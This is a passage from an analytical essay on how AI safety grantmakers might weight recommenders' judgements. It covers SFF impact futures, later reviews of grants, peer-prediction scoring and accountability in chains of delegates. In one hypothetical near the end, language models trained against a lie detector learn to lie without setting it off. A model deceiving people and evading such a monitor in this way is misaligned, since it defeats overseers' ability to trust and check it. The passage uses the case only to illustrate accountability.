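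But even the best question leaves a lot unsettled. If they learned that the tool works, Ana might raise her estimate of Q's value from 1 to 2.4, while Cho might go up to 12. They would then agree on the facts about the tool but still differ by a factor of five on Q's value, because they disagree about how much a working lie detector would help to make AI safe. No result due within months is likely to settle that, so a funder can only compare recommenders' answers to such questions with each other or with the views of people who look back later.

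## Letting later evaluators judge earlier recommendations

A funder that can't observe a grant's true value can have someone judge the grant again later, with more evidence, and treat that judgement as the outcome. Recommenders whose grants still look good get bigger budgets, and the others get smaller ones. Their weights then depend on a track record made up of other people's opinions.

### How impact futures settle

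The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most developed version of this approach. About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve urgent grants without waiting for the next S-process round. In February 2025 their budgets totaled about $20 million, all from Jaan Tallinn, according to SFF. The budgets are only entries in a spreadsheet, and Speculators never receive the money.

SFF explains the rules with a Speculator called Alice, who starts with $200,000.

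1. Alice recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant and her budget drops to $150,000. SFF also records an "impact future", which will add something to her budget later.
2. Recommenders evaluate the Beta Institute in the next round. Tallinn pays only the part of their recommendation above $50,000, since the institute already has the rest.
3. The software calculates what the institute's first $50,000 was worth, on a scale where the most valuable dollar Tallinn grants in the round is worth $1. Here the answer is $33,000.
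4. Tallinn chooses a total amount for settling all the impact futures. In the example it is three times the combined value of the Speculation Grants, so the multiplier is 3.
5. Alice's budget rises by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

The multiplier is a normalising factor:

multiplier = total settlement budget / combined first-dollar value of all Speculation Grants.

The multiplier makes the payouts add up to the amount Tallinn chose. If the combined value is $1 million and he sets aside $3 million, the multiplier is 3. If the other Speculators had chosen better grants and the combined value were $1.5 million, the multiplier would fall to 2 and Alice would get $216,000, even though the recommenders valued her grant just as highly. Speculators therefore compete with each other for influence, and a panel can't raise everyone's budget by rating all the grants generously.

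Some Speculators also serve as recommenders. If Alice did, she could raise her own budget by putting a huge value on the Beta Institute. To prevent this, the software removes all her values before it settles her impact future, but it doesn't correct for any influence she has had on the other recommenders' beliefs.

Alice also gets full credit for a grant that only came early. If the round would have given the Beta Institute $500,000 anyway, her $50,000 just arrived some months sooner, but her impact future settles as if she had supplied the most valuable part of the money. This may be acceptable in a programme designed for speed. A commenter on a post by Manifund (2026) wants a similar rule for the whole field, in which a large funder that backs a project repays the small funder who funded it first. Small funders would then have a reason to look for projects that large funders will like,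 instead of avoiding such projects.

Lightcone Commons also repays people who make early grants, using the first money that the projects they funded receive in the next round. Funders decide whether anyone's budget should grow, and Lightcone Commons encourages them to repay part of the cost of grants that nearly qualified.

### What Timaeus's later funding measures

Manifund calculates a 53-fold return on its $143,000 grant to Timaeus, using Coefficient Giving as the later judge. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised from all donors in 2023. This values Manifund's stake at $7.6 million.

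The 20% is a guess. Four of the seven founders named by Resolution come from Timaeus and three from UK AISI, which makes 20% look low. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI. If Irving could have raised most of the money without Timaeus, 5% would be reasonable too.

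| Credit to Timaeus | Return, counting $160 million | Value of Manifund's stake | Value of stake, counting only $108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

The last column excludes $52 million of the grant because that part depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. With the full grant, the stake is worth more than the $5.2 million cost of Manifund's whole programme only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. Without the $52 million, the stake is worth slightly less than that cost even if Timaeus deserves 20%.

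The comparison with a start-up also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its impact each year. If that fraction is e, the 2023 donors keep (1 − e)³ of their stake after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 fundraising rounds. With e = 20%, the $7.6 million falls to $3.9 million.

Some of the return also came from growth in the whole field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that kept the same share of that money would raise about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

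Later funding is some evidence that earlier work was good. Coefficient Giving could look at three years of Timaeus's work, and it presumably wouldn't have made its largest AI safety grant ever to people whose work had disappointed it. But the size of a grant also depends on what the work costs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and a lot of computing power for automated research. A theorist with an equally good idea who needed only a laptop would raise far less money, and the theorist's first backer would seem to have made a much worse investment.

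The return also doesn't show what difference the early money made. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. If so, Manifund's money mostly let Timaeus start several months earlier. That could be very valuable in a field that moves this fast, but a share of everything Timaeus did afterwards shouldn't be counted as the grant's effect.

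### Reviews of old grants

Reviewers can also look at what grantees produced. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for two rounds of a fund that now gives almost entirely to AI safety. He searched briefly for each grantee at least two years after the grant and compared what he found with what he thought the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
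| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Of the 23 he reviewed, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected. That share might have been as high as 74% if he could have seen the six obscure ones properly. At first he suspected that those projects had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

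"As successful as expected" is also an awkward standard for setting weights, because a recommender can meet it by expecting little. One of the two cases Sempere published is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he still didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He kept the other verdicts private, partly because they were speculative and a mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

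Richardson's review covers only six of the roughly 185 grants Manifund had made by then, based on the totals in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Three of the six worked well and three were poor fits. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, looked for early projects that needed money fast, that bigger funders might miss, and that a regrantor was especially well placed to judge.

| Grant | Amount | Richardson's verdict |
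|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Good: first funding, from people who knew the team |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Good: filled a gap that other donors avoided |
| A yearly overview of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick money that attracted more |
| AI Frontiers, a site for AI safety writing | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor was leading the project |
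| A confidential benchmark by Epoch AI | $200,000 | Poor fit: large, secretive and possibly harmful |
| SaferAI, a policy organisation | $100,000 | Poor fit: may have been growing too fast |

The three poor fits received almost three times as much money as the three good ones. But Richardson was judging whether Manifund was the right funder, and he thinks some of the poor fits may do excellent work. Some of the regrantors disagreed with him. Dan Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and Adam Gleave stood by the grant to SaferAI. Neel Nanda, who had helped pay for the overview of research, was less enthusiastic about it than Richardson was. If Manifund had used the review to set budgets, it would have had to decide whether a new employee's low-confidence opinion should outweigh the regrantors' opinions.

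### Learning the judges' taste

The main weakness of all these methods is that the later judge may share the earlier recommender's mistakes. SFF acknowledges that Alice's best strategy for growing her budget is to make grants that the next round will consider highly valuable. She can fund things the round won't like, but she will lose influence by doing so.

In the running example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each have $100,000 to spend as Speculators, and each funds their favourite project. The funder sets aside $300,000 to settle the three grants, and every dollar a project receives is worth the same. Only the later panel differs between the columns.

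| | Budget if the panel thinks like Ana | Budget if the panel thinks like Cho |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who funded P | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben, who funded R | $125,000 | $80,000 |
| Cho, who funded Q | $25,000 | $180,000 |

Cho ends up with 8% or 60% of the money, although nobody has learned anything about P, Q or R. If the panel thinks like Ana and similar proposals come up in a second round, Cho's budget falls to about $4,800. Cho can then either give up on projects like Q or start recommending what Ana would.

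Even a small overlap between judge and recommender can reverse the ranking. Say one recommender is right about 70% of proposals, another is right about 60%, and the judge is also right 60% of the time. If all three make their mistakes independently, the judge agrees with the better recommender 54% of the time and with the weaker one 52%. Now suppose that the judge and the weaker recommender get their view of one proposal in twenty from the same source. They always agree on those proposals, so their overall agreement is

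0.05 + 0.95 × 0.52 = 54.4%,

and the weaker recommender comes out ahead.

The overlap at SFF is probably larger than that, because Speculators and recommenders come from the same small field and some people belong to both groups. Nate Soares, for example, is on SFF's public list of Speculators and was a recommender in 2025. Speculators do choose their grants without knowing who the next recommenders will be, so they can't easily cater to one person's taste.

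The later judges may not be better informed. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 recommender named Zach doubts having read a single application in full and says several recommenders were predictably bad choices. SFF replied that it asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on only 50. A Speculator who had spent a week with the Beta Institute might well know more about it than the panel that settles the grant.

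### Five judges and eighteen projects

A small trial shows how much actual results can change a judge's mind. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold set up an "impact market", in which investors fund charitable projects in advance and a donor later buys the credit for the successes. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that, after six months, five judges valued 18 projects, mostly about forecasting. The donors paid the median valuation, plus extra for two projects they especially liked.

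Seeing a project's results can change a judge's first impression, at least when there is a finished website to look at. Austin Chen, one of the judges, writes in *Austin's Scores* that the Base Rate Times, a news site based on prediction markets, looked like a scam to him at first. He later counted it among the three projects that produced almost all the value.

The judges still had trouble assigning a number to the value of what they saw. Chen could imagine changing any of his valuations by a factor of two, and noticed that he was basing them partly on how much money and time people had put in. Alexander calculated that a series of university workshops might be worth $100,000 if enough students went on to useful careers, but the judges settled on $7,500.

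The judges disagreed most about an unfinished project, Devansh Mehta's impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, who was also one of the regrantors behind Timaeus, valued it at $50,000. The median was $1,000, and the mean would have been at least $10,000. Alexander felt the method had failed here, because the judges had to guess at the project's future, with the usual suspicion of strange and ambitious ideas. Judges will have to make the same kind of guess about most alignment research when the next round comes, and about much of it even years later.

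### Independent judges, longer waits and audits

Because a little overlap can reverse a ranking, a funder should care more about a later judge's independence than their expertise. It could choose judges who didn't pick the recommenders and don't know the applicants, and hide from them who recommended each grant. It could also use several panels that disagree. If the funder averaged the budgets from the two panels in the example, Ana would have 32% and Ben and Cho 34% each. This nearly restores equal weights, which is appropriate if the judges can't agree on who was right.

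The longer evaluators wait, the more they can judge a project by its results rather than its prospects. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 once the project had gone as far as it was going to. SFF could similarly settle part of each impact future in the next round and the rest three years later. But records get worse with time. When Astral Codex Ten collected reports on an earlier grants programme for *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, many grantees didn't reply, and those who did were reporting on their own work.

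Neither change helps with good proposals that everybody turned down. SFF guarantees a place in its round only to applicants who already have a Speculation Grant, although recommenders can add others. If all the Speculators overlook a brilliant project, nobody's budget shrinks. In the impact market, for example, nobody invested in the Base Rate Times. Its founder paid for it himself, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful of the 18.

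A funder could check for such mistakes by drawing 20 rejected proposals at random, mixing them with 20 funded ones and asking a new judge to score all 40 without knowing which had been funded. If 5% of the rejected proposals were excellent, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Recommenders who had argued for it would then get credit that they wouldn't get if only funded grants were judged.

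The judge would still be guessing about projects that never happened. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests asking rejected applicants whether they made progress without the grant. This is cheap but covers only people who could afford to go ahead. Funding a few rejected proposals at random would cost more but would show what the recommenders had missed among all kinds of applicants, including those who couldn't proceed without a grant.

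### Paying for finished work

Retroactive prizes let a funder reward good work that every recommender overlooked. They also need no investors, which may be an advantage. Manifund (2024) became less excited about impact markets after running several, because it hadn't found a case where they led to better funding decisions. In one programme the best projects had received no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well there. It also found judging slow and not much fun. Fewer staff took part each month, and the final valuations were a month late.

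The Optimism Collective, which runs a blockchain network, has used retroactive prizes on a far larger scale. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that it paid out over $100 million in four rounds. Selected voters with equal votes judge what projects have already achieved, but their allocations still vary a lot. Briman and colleagues suggest that voters know different things, prefer projects in their own fields and may worry about how their votes will look. Optimism used a different voting rule in each round, and under all four, voters could sometimes gain by misreporting their views. A funder that relies on later judges therefore has to decide how to weight them.

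Prizes also disadvantage people without savings. An alignment researcher who needs a year of salary and expensive computing can't wait for a reward unless an investor or a Speculator pays first.

A more serious objection is that prizes can encourage reckless projects. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that investors profit when a risky project turns out well but pay nothing for the damage when it doesn't. Suppose a $50,000 project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $3 million of harm, which averages out to $1 million of harm. If success earns the investor $150,000 and failure earns nothing, the expected payout is $75,000, so the investor can expect a $25,000 profit from funding it.

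SFF's quick settlement is less exposed to this problem, because the recommenders usually value a project before anyone knows how the gamble turned out, and they can mark it down for the risk. A longer wait removes that protection, because the later judge would have to work out what the grant was worth when Alice made it, counting harm that could have happened but didn't, and the results don't show that.

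## Scoring recommenders against one another

A funder could also score recommenders before any research results come in, by comparing their answers with one another's. Economists call this peer prediction, and it produces a peer score.

The simplest peer score is how often a recommender agrees with the majority, which is like using the rest of the panel as Abramowitz and Mattei's judge. But this gives recommenders a reason to say what they expect the others to say. If only Cho sees the merit of Q, saying so lowers Cho's score. A panel could even get perfect scores by rejecting every proposal unread. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite experiments with peer prediction in which people settled on dishonest patterns more often than on honest answers. Researchers have therefore looked for rules under which people score best by answering honestly.

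### Answers that are more common than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Let fₖ be the share of people who give answer k, gₖ the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ one person's own prediction. If that person gives answer j, their score is

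ln(fⱼ / gⱼ) + Σ fₖ ln(yₖ / fₖ).

The first term is positive if the answer is surprisingly common. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose a large panel votes on whether Q is worth funding. Half of such proposals are good. Good ones get a yes vote from 40% of recommenders and bad ones from 10%, so the majority votes no either way. Every recommender knows these figures. Those who vote yes on Q think it has an 80% chance of being good, so they predict that 34% of the panel will vote yes. Those who vote no give it a 40% chance and predict 22%.

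| | Predicted yes votes | Score if Q is good | Score if Q is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | 34% | +0.42 | −0.99 |
| Votes no | 22% | −0.28 | +0.11 |

If Q is good, 40% vote yes, which is more than anyone predicted, and the correct minority gets the better score.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to choose answers instead of scoring people. Over 490 questions, picking the "surprisingly popular" answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Their questions about art prices are the most like grantmaking, because valuable works are rare and people tend to guess low. For a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes was enough to call a work expensive.

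The serum is hard to use with a small panel. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says it needs at least 16 responses when the choice is between publishing and declining, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had only 12 recommenders in 2025. The serum also works only with fixed categories such as yes and no, so Cho couldn't use it to say that Q is a 9.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's Bayesian truth serum to train language models not to simply tell users what they want to hear. It repeats two of Prelec's warnings, that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is and when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both seem likely in alignment research. Many recommenders publish their views, so their colleagues can guess who will vote for an interpretability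 project. If everyone correctly predicts 40% yes votes, yes and no both score zero. The paper uses groups of 64. It would be easy to get 64 answers from an AI recommender, but answers from one model will probably share many of its mistakes.

### Correcting for a noisy stand-in

Surrogate scoring treats another recommender's answer as a stand-in for the truth and corrects for how often such answers are wrong. Let m be the chance that the stand-in says no to a good project, and f the chance that it says yes to a bad one. If a forecast would score S₁ when the project is good and S₀ when it is bad, Liu and Chen's corrected score is

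[(1 − f)S₁ − mS₀] / (1 − m − f) if the stand-in says yes, and

[(1 − m)S₀ − fS₁] / (1 − m − f) if it says no.

Say Cho gives Q an 80% chance of being good, m is 30% and f is 10%. Cho's Brier score would be 0.04 if Q is good and 0.64 if it is bad. The corrected score is −0.26 if the stand-in says yes and 0.74 if it says no. The −0.26 looks odd, since a Brier score can't be negative, but if Q is good the average is

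0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04,

which is what Cho would have scored against the truth. If Q is bad, the average is 0.64, also correct.

However, a single corrected score is very noisy. Here the score's standard deviation is 0.46 if Q is good, so it would take 84 projects like Q to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

Liu and Chen can estimate m and f from the recommenders' answers alone. They calculate the share of projects that one randomly drawn recommender approves, the share that two both approve, and the share that three all approve. In this example, with 40% of projects good, those shares are 34%, 20.2% and 13.8%. Only one other situation would produce the same three numbers: 60% of projects are good, and recommenders approve 10% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A funder who knows whether more than half of the projects are good can rule this out.

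Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements and on a forecasting contest with over 1,000 participants. The corrected scores came close to people's true scores, while truth serum scores mostly failed to rank people by accuracy. (They admit that the comparison with the serum may not be entirely fair, because its scores are on a different scale.)

But the method underestimated people's errors on some hard questions. On general knowledge questions, participants got 49% of one kind wrong and 45% of the other, barely better than guessing, but the method estimated 35% and 31%. For dermatologists judging skin lesions, the true error rates were 29% and 43%, and the estimates were 13% and 29%. Shared misconceptions are a likely reason, because the method assumes people agree only when the truth leads them to the same answer.

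### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. A team's score is (p − M)², where p is its prediction and M is the other team's median, and lower scores are better. For example, a team that predicts 8% when the other team's median is 5% scores 0.0009. The team can learn its score as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2050.

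Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why reciprocal scoring might produce accurate forecasts. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring methods. Forecasters scored reciprocally were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

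The method discourages people from using knowledge that they think others lack. Suppose Cho gives Q a 70% chance of success but expects the other team's median to be 25%. Cho would expect a penalty of 0.20 for answering 70% and no penalty for answering 25%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore want to use only forecasters with proven accuracy and to set rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. An alignment funder who could already identify people with proven accuracy would need peer scores much less.

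Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock designed their plan for tournaments like the one the Forecasting Research Institute held later that year. They pair each question that will take years to resolve with a question about the other team's forecast, so that forecasters get feedback within days. They call this a "silver-standard" measure and want to check it against questions that do resolve.

Good reciprocal scores can't settle a disagreement between camps that know each other's views well. Once the worried and sceptical groups in the institute's exercise on AI had heard each other's forecasts, each could have predicted the other's perfectly.

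### Peer scores as weights

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) reports the most relevant test for a funder who wants to set weights. The test used 14 datasets, each with 50 to 122 yes/no questions and 20 to 3,086 participants. Seven came from forecasting competitions and seven from the studies by Prelec and colleagues. Wang, Liu and Chen calculated five kinds of peer score, including surrogate scores. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth of participants by score, or of the top ten people if that was more.

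The table gives some results for surrogate scoring. Its Brier scores are on a scale twice as large as the one used earlier, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Questions | Everyone's average | Average of top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.290 | 0.225 |
| World events (one of seven datasets) | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| State capitals (one of three) | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| General knowledge | 0.480 | 0.474 |
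| Skin lesions | 0.441 | 0.436 |
| Art prices (one of two) | 0.473 | 0.522 |

Choosing people this way cut the average error by 21% to 24%, depending on the peer score. It was significantly better than the simple average on eight to ten of the datasets and significantly worse on one. This is a much larger gain than most attempts to beat equal weights have achieved, and the method required no known answers.

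The gains were uneven, though. They were small in the competition where people made fewer than 40 forecasts each. The majority was right less than 70% of the time in four datasets, and in three of those, the last three in the table, surrogate scoring helped very little or did harm. Judging alignment proposals is probably more like answering the questions in those datasets than like naming state capitals.

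Panel size is another obstacle. SFF asks each recommender to form opinions on about 50 proposals, which may be enough for scoring, but its main track has only six recommenders. A rule that always keeps at least ten people would keep all six and weight them equally, so a funder would have to use a finer weighting on a panel much smaller than any in the test.

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a use closer to research funding, in which forecasters judged scientific claims and forecasters with better surrogate scores got more weight. It cautions that without the true answers, little can be said about whether the top-scoring forecasters were actually the best experts.

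### When peers can identify the best expert

Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, ask when a decision-maker can find the best expert without ever learning who was right. One of their examples is a university department that hires young researchers years before anyone knows who will be a star.

Their method combines the experts' forecasts into a reference answer, such as the majority's yes or no, and moves weight towards experts who score well against it. If the reference answer ŷ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and is wrong with probability η, an expert who forecasts p scores

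(p − ŷ)² + 2ηp(1 − p),

with lower scores better. The second term removes the reward for echoing the majority. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of success and the majority is wrong 30% of the time. The majority will then say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Without the second term, an expert would do best by forecasting 66%, and with it, the best forecast is 90%.

Liu and Helmbold prove that, over many questions, this leads to decisions nearly as good as the best expert's, under these conditions:

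- The reference answer is wrong less than half the time, and its error rate stays constant.
- If the experts are split randomly into two groups, the groups' reference answers make their errors independently.
- The best expert scores at least slightly better than the second best.

The split makes it possible to estimate η from how often each group says yes and how often both do, without knowing the truth. The guarantee is weaker when the majority is less reliable. Its main error term is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η), so it is ten times as large when η is 45% as when the majority is always right (η = 0).

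All the methods in this section need some version of the first two conditions, that the group's answers carry some information about the truth and that people don't all make the same errors. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong if the available evidence is misleading.

### How a shared mistake earns weight

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho belong to a large panel that votes yes or no on 100 proposals. Seventy are ordinary, and the majority gets all of those right. The other 30 are in the same area as Q, and the majority gets all of them wrong because most of the panel believes a mistaken argument about that area. Ana always follows the argument, Ben usually does, and Cho rarely does.

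| | Right on the 70 | Right on the 30 | True accuracy | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 56 | 0 | 56% | 86% |
| Ben | 56 | 6 | 62% | 80% |
| Cho | 63 | 27 | 90% | 66% |

The majority is right 70% of the time, which is better than chance. But if the funder splits the panel in two, both halves give the same answers to all 100 proposals. A funder using Liu and Helmbold's method would conclude that the majority is never wrong and treat agreement with it as accuracy.

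| Log-odds weights based on | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| Agreement | 47% | 36% | 17% |

Ana gets the most weight because she sticks most closely to the mistaken view. With these weights, Q's average score in the running example is 2.7, below R's 5.2 and P's 5.0. With weights based on true accuracy, Q would come first with 7.2. The truth serum would help Cho only if more people shared Cho's view than the panel expected.

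### Schools of thought and a few known answers

Alignment research probably meets the first condition for practical questions, such as whether a team can build what it promises. It's much less clear that the majority is better than chance at judging which research agendas will matter, because the field has had so little feedback.

Schools of thought in alignment research make it doubtful that recommenders' judgments are independent. People who think mechanistic interpretability is promising tend to have read the same arguments, and so do people who think it was a mistake. If a panel has seven members of one school and three of another, and two panellists agree on 90% of proposals when they share a school and 50% when they don't, then members of the larger school agree with the other panellists 77% of the time on average, and members of the smaller school 59% of the time. Log-odds weights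 based on these averages give the larger school 89% of the total weight, although it has only 70% of the seats. The choice of panellists therefore determines which school looks more accurate.

The funder could instead compare each recommender only with members of the other school. With these numbers, everyone would agree with the other school half the time and nobody would receive any weight, which is reasonable when there's no evidence about who is right. If one recommender agreed with the other school noticeably more often than the rest of their own school did, that would be better evidence of skill, since members of different schools are less likely to share a mistake.

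Wang, Liu and Chen also advise caution when forecasters talk to each other first or when they are machines trained on similar data with similar methods. SFF and Lightcone Commons both encourage discussion, so they would have to collect answers for peer scoring before the discussion begins.

A few questions with known answers can partly fix this problem. Liu and Helmbold recommend using them to estimate the majority's error rate instead of scoring each expert, because the funder then has to estimate only one number, however large the panel. With 20 known answers and a true error rate of 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject the assumption that the majority is never wrong.

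In the example with 100 proposals, a funder who knows that the majority is wrong 30% of the time can also detect shared errors. If a recommender's errors are independent of the majority's, an agreement rate of A with the majority implies an accuracy of (A − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6). This formula gives the correct accuracy for Cho, 90%, but an impossible 140% for Ana, so the funder can tell that Ana is repeating the majority's errors.

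This works only if the questions with known answers cover the subjects the panel gets wrong. Questions that resolve within months are mostly about software, papers and experiments. If the panel is good at those but wrong about which dangers are real, its measured error rate will be low, and the correction will leave Cho with too little weight where it matters most.

For questions that won't resolve, a funder could commission confidential, independent reviews from capable outsiders who haven't read the field's usual arguments, and score recommenders on how well they predict the verdicts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest the general method, in which a decision-maker with a private signal asks advisers to predict it and scores their predictions against it. They have tested this only in simulations.

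In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the private signal is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose reviews are equally accurate, half of the proposals are good, and one recommender knows exactly which. Scored against those reviews, that recommender's Brier score would be only 0.028 better than that of someone who knew nothing, and the gap would reach twice its standard error only after 128 reviewed proposals.

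## Who answers for a grant made through a chain of delegates

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a fund and the fund lets Ben allocate it. Ben spends it all on Q, the lie detector for language models, because Dee thinks highly of the project. Two years later, developers discover that training their models against the detector has taught the models to lie without setting it off. Somebody should be able to explain why the grant looked like a good idea, and the explanation should affect who makes the next grant.

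In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a reward or a damaged reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, but if it can't, the actor is only volunteering information.

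By this definition, publishing a list of grants doesn't make anybody accountable. The list lets people ask about the grants, but no reader has the job of asking, and nobody has to reply.

Bovens describes parliamentary government as a chain in which voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to officials, and each delegate explains its actions to whoever delegated to it. Everyone in the middle is both an actor, who gives explanations, and a forum, which receives them, and the same is true of the grant to Q.

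| Who explains | What they have to explain | Who can question them | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | why Q looked promising | Ben | Ben stops asking Dee for advice |
| Ben | why Dee's opinion was enough | the fund | a smaller budget next time |
| The fund | why it chose Ben | the donor | the donor gives elsewhere |

### What weakens along the chain

As a verdict passes along the chain, the reasons for it are lost first. Dee may have talked to Ben for an hour and mentioned two serious doubts. Ben might reduce this to a paragraph in his notes, and the fund's report to the donor might have one line about Q. Shortening makes the verdict less accurate and also removes what the donor would need to question it. By the time the donor asks, Ben may honestly have forgotten the doubts.

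A chain of delegates also makes it harder to say whose fault a bad grant was. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Outsiders can't easily tell who contributed what to a decision, and people often leave before its results appear. An organisation's conduct can then come from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". This is a particular danger in alignment funding, where results take years and SFF's panels change between rounds.

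Bovens lists four ways around the problem. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or only the person at the top, who then deals with everybody below. It can also hold any member responsible for everything, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Judging each person by their own contribution is the fairest method but takes the most information. A donor will usually find it easier to stop giving to the fund, but this also takes money away from recommenders who did nothing wrong.

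Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, propose a measure in which each person's share of the responsibility is proportional to how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Here is how that might work for Q, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Chance of the harmful grant after this step | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has acted yet | 5% | |
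| The donor picks the fund | 10% | 5% |
| The fund picks Ben | 30% | 21% |
| Dee praises Q to Ben | 80% | 53% |
| Ben approves the grant | 100% | 21% |

Dee has more than half the responsibility, although Dee's name may not appear in the fund's records. Nobody would know these probabilities in a real case, but a funder can still ask which step made the mistake likely.

Consequences also become less likely further down the chain, because each person can usually punish only the next one down. The donor can leave the fund but can't stop Ben from consulting Dee. If each of the three forums in the chain acts on a bad grant half the time, and only after the one above it has acted, Dee will face consequences for one bad grant in eight, and even then may go on advising Ana.

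### Experiments on shifting the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by delegating. They put students into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could choose a split or leave the choice to the second. One of the last two players could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

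| Who chose the unfair split | Points the first player lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first player delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another person removed more than two-thirds of the first player's punishment. Delegating to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split, helped less. (The last row comes from a separate version of the game, in which first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points.)

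First players seemed to understand the advantage. When nobody could punish them, 17% delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the victims didn't learn to blame the delegators more.

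Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) found in *Self-Interest through Delegation* that delegation can also leave the people affected worse off. In three experiments, people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as shared responsibility, where the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders.

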